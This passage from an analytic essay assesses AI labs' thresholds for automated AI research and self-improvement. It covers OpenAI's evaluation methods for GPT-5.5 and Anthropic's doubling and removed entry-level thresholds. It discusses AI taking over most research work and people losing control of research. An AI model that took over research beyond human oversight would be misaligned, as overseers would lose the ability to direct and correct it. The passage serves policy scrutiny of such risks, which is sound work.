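OpenAI has had less outside scrutiny here. According to the critique of its red line, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 report without an external evaluator. For its research figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and excluded cases with uncertain outcomes from its success rates. It published these methods and their limits, which is more than most companies do.

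AI could meet any of these thresholds. As warnings of runaway progress, the replacement tests and OpenAI's fivefold test include too little, because research could become dangerously fast well before AI met them. Thresholds based on AI's share of code, or on acceleration regardless of its cause, include too much. Anthropic's doubling threshold comes closest to including the right models, but there is no way to decide whether models near the line meet it, and Anthropic now seems to be near the line. For keeping people in control of research, even the doubling threshold includes too little, since AI could take over most of the work while progress stayed steady. The old entry-level threshold would have given the earliest warning of lost control, but Anthropic removed it just as it was becoming hard to rule out that its models met it.
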